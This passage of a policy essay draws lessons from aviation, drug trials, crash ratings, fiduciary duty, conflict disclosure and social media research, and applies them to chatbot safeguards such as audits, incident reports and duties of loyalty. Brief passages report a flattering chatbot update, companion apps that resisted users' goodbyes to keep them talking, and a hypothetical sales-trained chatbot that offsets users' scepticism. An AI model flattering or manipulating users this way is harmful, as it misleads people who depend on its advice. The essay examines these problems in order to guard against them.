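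Flying has become far safer since then. Fortune (2025) reports an estimate by Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide from 1968 to 1977, compared with one for every 13.7 million from 2018 to 2022. A press account quoted by Econlib credits voluntary reporting without punishment for much of the recent improvement in the United States. But engines, navigation and training also improved, so the fall in deaths does not show how much any one safeguard contributed.

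Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*, studied the safety records of 64 airlines from 1990 to 2007. According to The Enterprise, airlines improved after their own and other airlines' accidents, but learned from near-misses only when the danger was obvious. This supports accident investigation more clearly than near-miss reporting. It also suggests that collecting reports does little good unless someone recognises which of the harmless-looking incidents matter.

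Passengers do not need to read any of this, because regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft whatever passengers think of it. They grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. But certification had already failed in that case, because the FAA had approved the aircraft without fully understanding the flight-control software that contributed to both crashes.

### Medicines and proof that they work

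Before 1962, American drug companies had to show that a new drug was safe but not that it worked. That year, Congress began requiring "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from well-controlled studies, after thalidomide, a sedative sold mainly outside the United States, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. In a typical study, researchers randomly give some patients the drug and others a dummy pill, then compare the two groups. The comparison shows how similar people fared without the drug, which no single patient can observe.

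The Food and Drug Administration also applied the new standard to drugs it had approved since 1938. By 1984 it had reviewed about 3,400 products and found roughly 30% of them ineffective. Doctors had prescribed many of the ineffective ones for years, so neither their experience nor their patients' had been enough to show that the drugs didn't work.

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 law did patients more harm than good. The number of new drugs had fallen by more than half, and he thought doctors had already been quick to abandon drugs that did not work. But the fall began before 1962, and other countries also saw fewer new drugs, so the law cannot explain all of it. The review of older drugs also counts against Peltzman's confidence in doctors. Still, delay is a real drawback of requiring proof, and a useful chatbot that had to wait for a trial would be delayed too.

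A trial helps only if it measures the outcome that matters. In the 1980s doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting this to prevent sudden deaths. When researchers tested two of these drugs against a placebo, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo. The drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats that doctors could see on a monitor, but they also killed some of the people who took them. A chatbot company that tests whether users feel better after each conversation could make a similar mistake.

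### Crash tests and driverless cars

Car buyers cannot test how well a car protects them in a crash, but they can look up its crash-test ratings. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit organisation, has crash-tested and rated cars since the 1990s, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The institute's research on real crashes found that drivers of cars with its top rating in a frontal test were 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars with its lowest rating. The ratings therefore give buyers accurate information about safety, though people who choose highly rated cars may also drive more carefully.

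Ratings also change what manufacturers build, sometimes too narrowly. In 2012 the institute began testing crashes at the front corner on the driver's side, and many models did badly. Manufacturers strengthened them, but when the institute later tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had earned the top rating, only one did as well there. Chatbot makers could similarly remove flattery from answers to the questions in a published test and leave it in other answers, so testers would need to keep some questions secret and change them often.

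Driverless cars have a good safety record but have not yet won much public trust. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles over 271.3 million miles up to June 2026. That is 82% below its estimate of 3.77 for human drivers on comparable streets. These are the company's own figures, but IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports a similar 81% reduction in an independent study of about 50 million earlier miles.

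Even so, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026, according to Sataua's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Three of the cars had entered a construction closure, and another had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic. Nobody was hurt. Similar incidents had led to a restriction in May, and Waymo's fixes had not solved the problem. The ban will last until the company shows that its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

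The ban is compatible with the safety record because Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways. A low average crash rate on city streets is weak evidence of how the cars will handle a closed freeway lane at night. California bases permission on how the cars perform in the situation where they failed, which is stricter than judging them by their average crash rate.

Public trust has followed the record much less closely. In a February 2026 Pew survey, 71% of Americans said they would be uncomfortable riding in a driverless car (Bishop, *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*, 2026). JD Power's index of public confidence was 39 out of 100 in both 2024 and 2026, although the share of people who could correctly identify full automation rose from 43% to 58% (*Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled*, 2026).

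Experience may build trust more effectively than statistics. Bishop reports that 40% of people who had ridden in a driverless car would be very or extremely comfortable riding in one, compared with 5% of those who had not. But people who were already comfortable were probably more likely to try one, and people learn almost nothing from an uneventful ride about a risk of less than one injury crash per million miles.

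People may also expect more of machines than of each other. The GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, a statement from an association of state safety officials, objects that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. People seem to expect less of chatbots. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, students relied heavily on an assistant before they had seen any evidence that it was accurate. This may be because people can easily imagine a car crash before they get in, but find bad advice hard to recognise even after they receive it.

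Public records are useful only if they include both the harm and the amount of use. Driverless car companies must report crashes to the federal government, but they do not have to report miles driven. IIHS could calculate a crash rate for Waymo only because the company volunteers its mileage, and could not for its competitors. Counts of harmful chatbot conversations would have the same flaw unless companies also reported the total number of conversations.

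### A legal duty to put the client first

The law requires a fiduciary to put another person's interests ahead of their own. Doctors owe their patients duties of this kind, and so do registered investment advisers in the United States. For a long time, American brokers, who earn commissions on what they sell, only had to recommend suitable products. A broker could therefore recommend the suitable product that paid the highest commission.

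This difference let economists test whether the duty changes advice. In 2016 the US Department of Labor issued a rule extending fiduciary duty to brokers who advised on retirement savings. Brokers had often earned more by selling expensive variable annuities, which are retirement products whose value depends on investments. Mark Egan, Shan Ge and Johnny Tang found that sales of high-fee variable annuities fell by 52% after the rule was issued. A court struck down the rule in 2018.

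Vivek Bhattacharya, Gastón Illanes and Manisha Padi compared states instead and found that where brokers owed clients a fiduciary duty, clients bought annuities with risk-adjusted returns about a quarter of a percentage point higher. The law improved advice in a way that clients' own vigilance would not have, because they could not easily have noticed such a small difference.

The effect is harder to measure in medicine, because no comparable group of doctors may legally put their own income first. Some evidence suggests that patients' trust depends on what they believe about doctors' interests. Research cited in *Keeping a Clean Reputation* found that patients who think doctors accept gifts from drug companies trust them significantly less. But patients cannot react to gifts they do not suspect, which are the ones the duty is meant to protect them from.

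### Why disclosure is a weak substitute

Lawmakers often require advisers to disclose a conflict of interest instead of removing it. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah) observes that nearly every policy on conflicts of interest includes disclosure. The idea is that clients who know about the conflict can allow for it.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested this idea by asking people to guess the value of coins in a jar. These "clients" saw the jar only briefly and from a distance, but an adviser who had inspected it closely suggested a figure. Some advisers earned more when the client's guess was accurate, and others earned more when it was high. The researchers told some clients how their adviser was paid. To the nearest dollar, the averages were:

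| How the adviser was paid | Adviser's suggestion | Client's guess |
|---|---|---|
| For accurate guesses | $16 | $14 |
| For high guesses, client not told | $20 | $17 |
| For high guesses, client told | $24 | $18 |

Clients who knew about the conflict were more sceptical, guessing about $6 below the advice, while clients who did not know guessed about $3 below it. But their advisers had raised the advice by $4, so the extra scepticism of about $3 did not make up for the extra bias. Clients earned less when they knew about the conflict, and their advisers earned more.

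Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons why advisers exaggerated. The advisers expected clients to discount the advice, so they inflated it in advance. They also felt they had been fair by giving a warning, which made exaggeration seem more acceptable. Later experiments in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) found evidence of both reasons. Showing clients biased and unbiased advice side by side was a partial remedy, because it helped them discount the biased advice more effectively.

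*Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reviews more encouraging studies, in which feedback, penalties or professional norms reduced the harm from disclosure. In experiments by Sunita Sah, for example, disclosure made advisers less biased when their profession expected them to put clients first. But Cain and Banker argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. A doctor who prescribes a sponsor's drug usually believes in it, and a patient has no reason to think otherwise.

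Clients who trust an adviser less may still follow the advice. Sah and colleagues found that disclosing a conflict of interest can increase the pressure to comply, because refusing the advice may look like an accusation of dishonesty. This pressure is probably weaker with a chatbot, although many people were polite to companion apps that tried to keep them talking after they said goodbye.

These results suggest that advertising labels and warnings will help chatbot users less than one might expect. In the experiment with warnings about flattery, too, people who were warned trusted the chatbot slightly less, but it influenced them about as much. A chatbot's maker, unlike the chatbot itself, might feel entitled to exaggerate after a disclosure, and training that rewards sales could teach a chatbot to compensate for users' scepticism.

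### Social media and the meaning of use

Social media companies grew without having to show that their products made users better off. They could point to billions of users who came back every day, and economists often infer from such choices that people benefit. Economists estimate the benefit by asking how much they would have to pay someone to give up the product.

Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, compared that measure with what happened when people actually gave up Facebook. According to Stanford Magazine, they recruited Americans who used Facebook for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to leave it for a price. The median price for four weeks was about $100. They then paid a randomly chosen group $102 to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections.

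People who left Facebook for an experiment were slightly happier, by about 0.09 standard deviations on a combined measure of wellbeing. They spent more time with friends and family and more time watching television alone. They knew less about the news and held less polarised political views. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Are We Better Off with Less Social Media?*, they used Facebook less than the control group after the experiment, and the price they asked to stay away longer was 14% lower.

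These people still seem to have valued Facebook after the experiment. Someone who had asked for $100 to leave would still ask for $86 after a 14% cut, and an early summary by Allcott and colleagues says such prices imply a substantial benefit. People may reasonably value news, invitations and contact with distant relatives even if these do not make them happier. The sample also left out anyone who demanded more than $102, whose results might have differed in either direction. But the fall in price suggests that many people had overestimated how much they would miss Facebook, and that they found this out only because someone paid them to leave.

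People may also use a product they would rather nobody had. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with American college students who used TikTok and Instagram. They offered students money to deactivate their accounts while everyone else stayed. They also asked how much students would pay, or need to be paid, for nearly everyone at their university to leave together. Real money was at stake in both cases.

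In an early version of the study, the average TikTok user would have had to be paid $59 to quit for four weeks while others stayed, but would have paid $28 to have everyone quit. For Instagram, the figures were $47 and $10. By this measure, the platforms made 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users worse off, according to Tech and Social Cohesion's *I'll pay money to get rid of social media*. Brookings reports that when the researchers asked students why they used an app they wished didn't exist, the most common answer was fear of missing out.

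The $59 measures how much worse off a student would be if they left TikTok while their friends stayed. Part of that loss exists only because the friends are on TikTok. The student would pay to be rid of the app, but a company looking at its logs would see a loyal daily user, and an economist relying on the $59 would count the student as better off for having it.

This kind of trap probably matters less for someone who confides in a chatbot at night, since it makes little difference to them whether their friends do the same. It could matter more at school or work. A student who would rather write essays unaided may use a chatbot because classmates' essays have become more polished. Allcott and colleagues' result applies more directly to private use. The American trial that blocked AI assistants for two weeks found a small fall in loneliness, about the same size as the rise in wellbeing from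 leaving Facebook.

### How chatbots differ from the safer cases

The safeguards in other industries worked partly because someone could observe the harm, connect it with a particular product and agree that it was a harm:

| | How problems come to light | How often the product changes | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliners | Investigators study each crash | Rarely, and major changes need approval | Deaths per boarding |
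| Medicines | Trials compare patients with and without the drug | The ingredient stays the same | Survival or relief of symptoms |
| Driverless cars | Companies must report crashes | Often, through software updates | Injury crashes per mile |
| Investment advice | Records show fees and returns | Occasionally | Returns after fees, for a given risk |
| Chatbots used for personal advice | Mostly in private, over months | Sometimes weekly | None that researchers agree on |

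Aircraft crashes are obvious, and investigators can recover the wreckage, but when someone drifts away from their friends after months of talking to a chatbot, often nobody connects the two. Suicides are an exception, because families and courts examine the conversations afterwards. Investigators who waited for visible disasters would therefore learn about the rarest and most serious harms and miss most of the others. Controlled trials avoid this problem, as they do with medicines.

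Frequent updates make chatbot trials harder. A company could replace a version before a four-week trial of it ended. OpenAI's flattering update of April 2025, for example, lasted less than four weeks. Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher whom Sataua interviewed, makes the same point about Waymo, whose record combines miles driven by many versions of its software. Updates are less of a problem if a company tests a lasting feature, such as memory or a friendly style, instead of a particular version.

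Such trials would need many people because the effects are small. Fréget and colleagues planned for 8,000 people. Detecting a change half as large as their target would take about four times as many, or 32,000. An academic team would struggle to recruit that many people, but they would be fewer than one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users.

The lack of an agreed measure of benefit is harder to overcome. An injury is bad for every passenger, but ending a marriage may be good for one person and bad for another. Researchers could start with outcomes that few users would want, such as greater loneliness or depression, and with conduct that is objectionable regardless of the outcome, such as lying about a product. This would set a minimum standard without defining a good life, though it would still miss a chatbot that gave thousands of people slightly worse career advice.

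### Audits, incident reports and duties for chatbots

Lawmakers have begun to adapt some of these safeguards. California's law on companion chatbots, Senate Bill 243, took effect in January 2026. It requires companies to say that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to publish how they respond to users who express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, companies must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. People injured by a violation of the law can sue.

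The yearly count will be hard to interpret. It could rise because more users are in distress, because the chatbot has become better at noticing distress, or because more people use the app. Legislators dropped earlier provisions that would have required outside audits and barred unpredictable rewards designed to increase engagement. The remaining provisions deal mostly with emergencies and disclosure, so they do little about ordinary dependence.

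Another California law, Senate Bill 53, requires large AI developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, normally within 15 days. The European Union's AI Act likewise requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. Both laws target severe harm, such as deaths. This narrow scope is practical because officials would learn little from millions of complaints about bad advice. But gradual isolation would probably not count as an incident under either law.

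A confidential reporting system like aviation's could cover less dramatic problems. Pilots make useful reporters because they notice their own mistakes, understand them and may die if others repeat them. Most chatbot users cannot recognise flattery as a fault. Employees who see test results and usage logs are better placed to spot such faults, and some of OpenAI's testers did notice that something was slightly off before the flattering update was released. Companies may object that such reports would reveal trade secrets. Aviation dealt with a similar fear by removing names and giving reports to an agency that could not punish anyone.

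Audits can find harm that no one has noticed. An auditor could repeat the goodbye test that De Freitas and colleagues ran on companion apps, or run the test for hidden advertising that Qiu and Mei propose. The main objection is that companies usually choose and pay their auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to please them.

A two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows that this objection is serious but that reforms can reduce the problem. Esther Duflo and colleagues found that auditors hired by the factories they inspected systematically reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was actually higher. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck their work. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. Pollution is easier to measure than the quality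 of advice, so the same reforms might achieve less with chatbots.

Some legal scholars would go further and impose a duty of loyalty. Jack Balkin has proposed treating online companies that hold personal data as "information fiduciaries", because users depend on them and cannot see what they do, much as patients depend on doctors. The argument seems stronger for chatbots than for the search engines and social networks he first had in mind, since people ask chatbots for advice they would otherwise seek from a professional.

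Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that a company's directors already owe duties to shareholders. They argued that if the company earns money by holding users' attention, its directors cannot be loyal to both shareholders and users, and that a vague duty to users might only make the business look more respectable. Evidence from finance partly answers this objection, because brokers also worked for firms with shareholders and their sales still changed when the law did. But deciding whether a chatbot should have told a man to apologise to his friend would be much harder for a court than comparing the fees on two annuities.

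A duty of loyalty would therefore be easiest to enforce against specific conduct. A court could decide from a company's records whether it had trained a chatbot to delay users who said goodbye, or had kept a feature after its own research showed that the feature made people lonelier. A company could avoid liability for keeping such a feature by not doing the research, but lawmakers could require the research, as they did with medicines in 1962.
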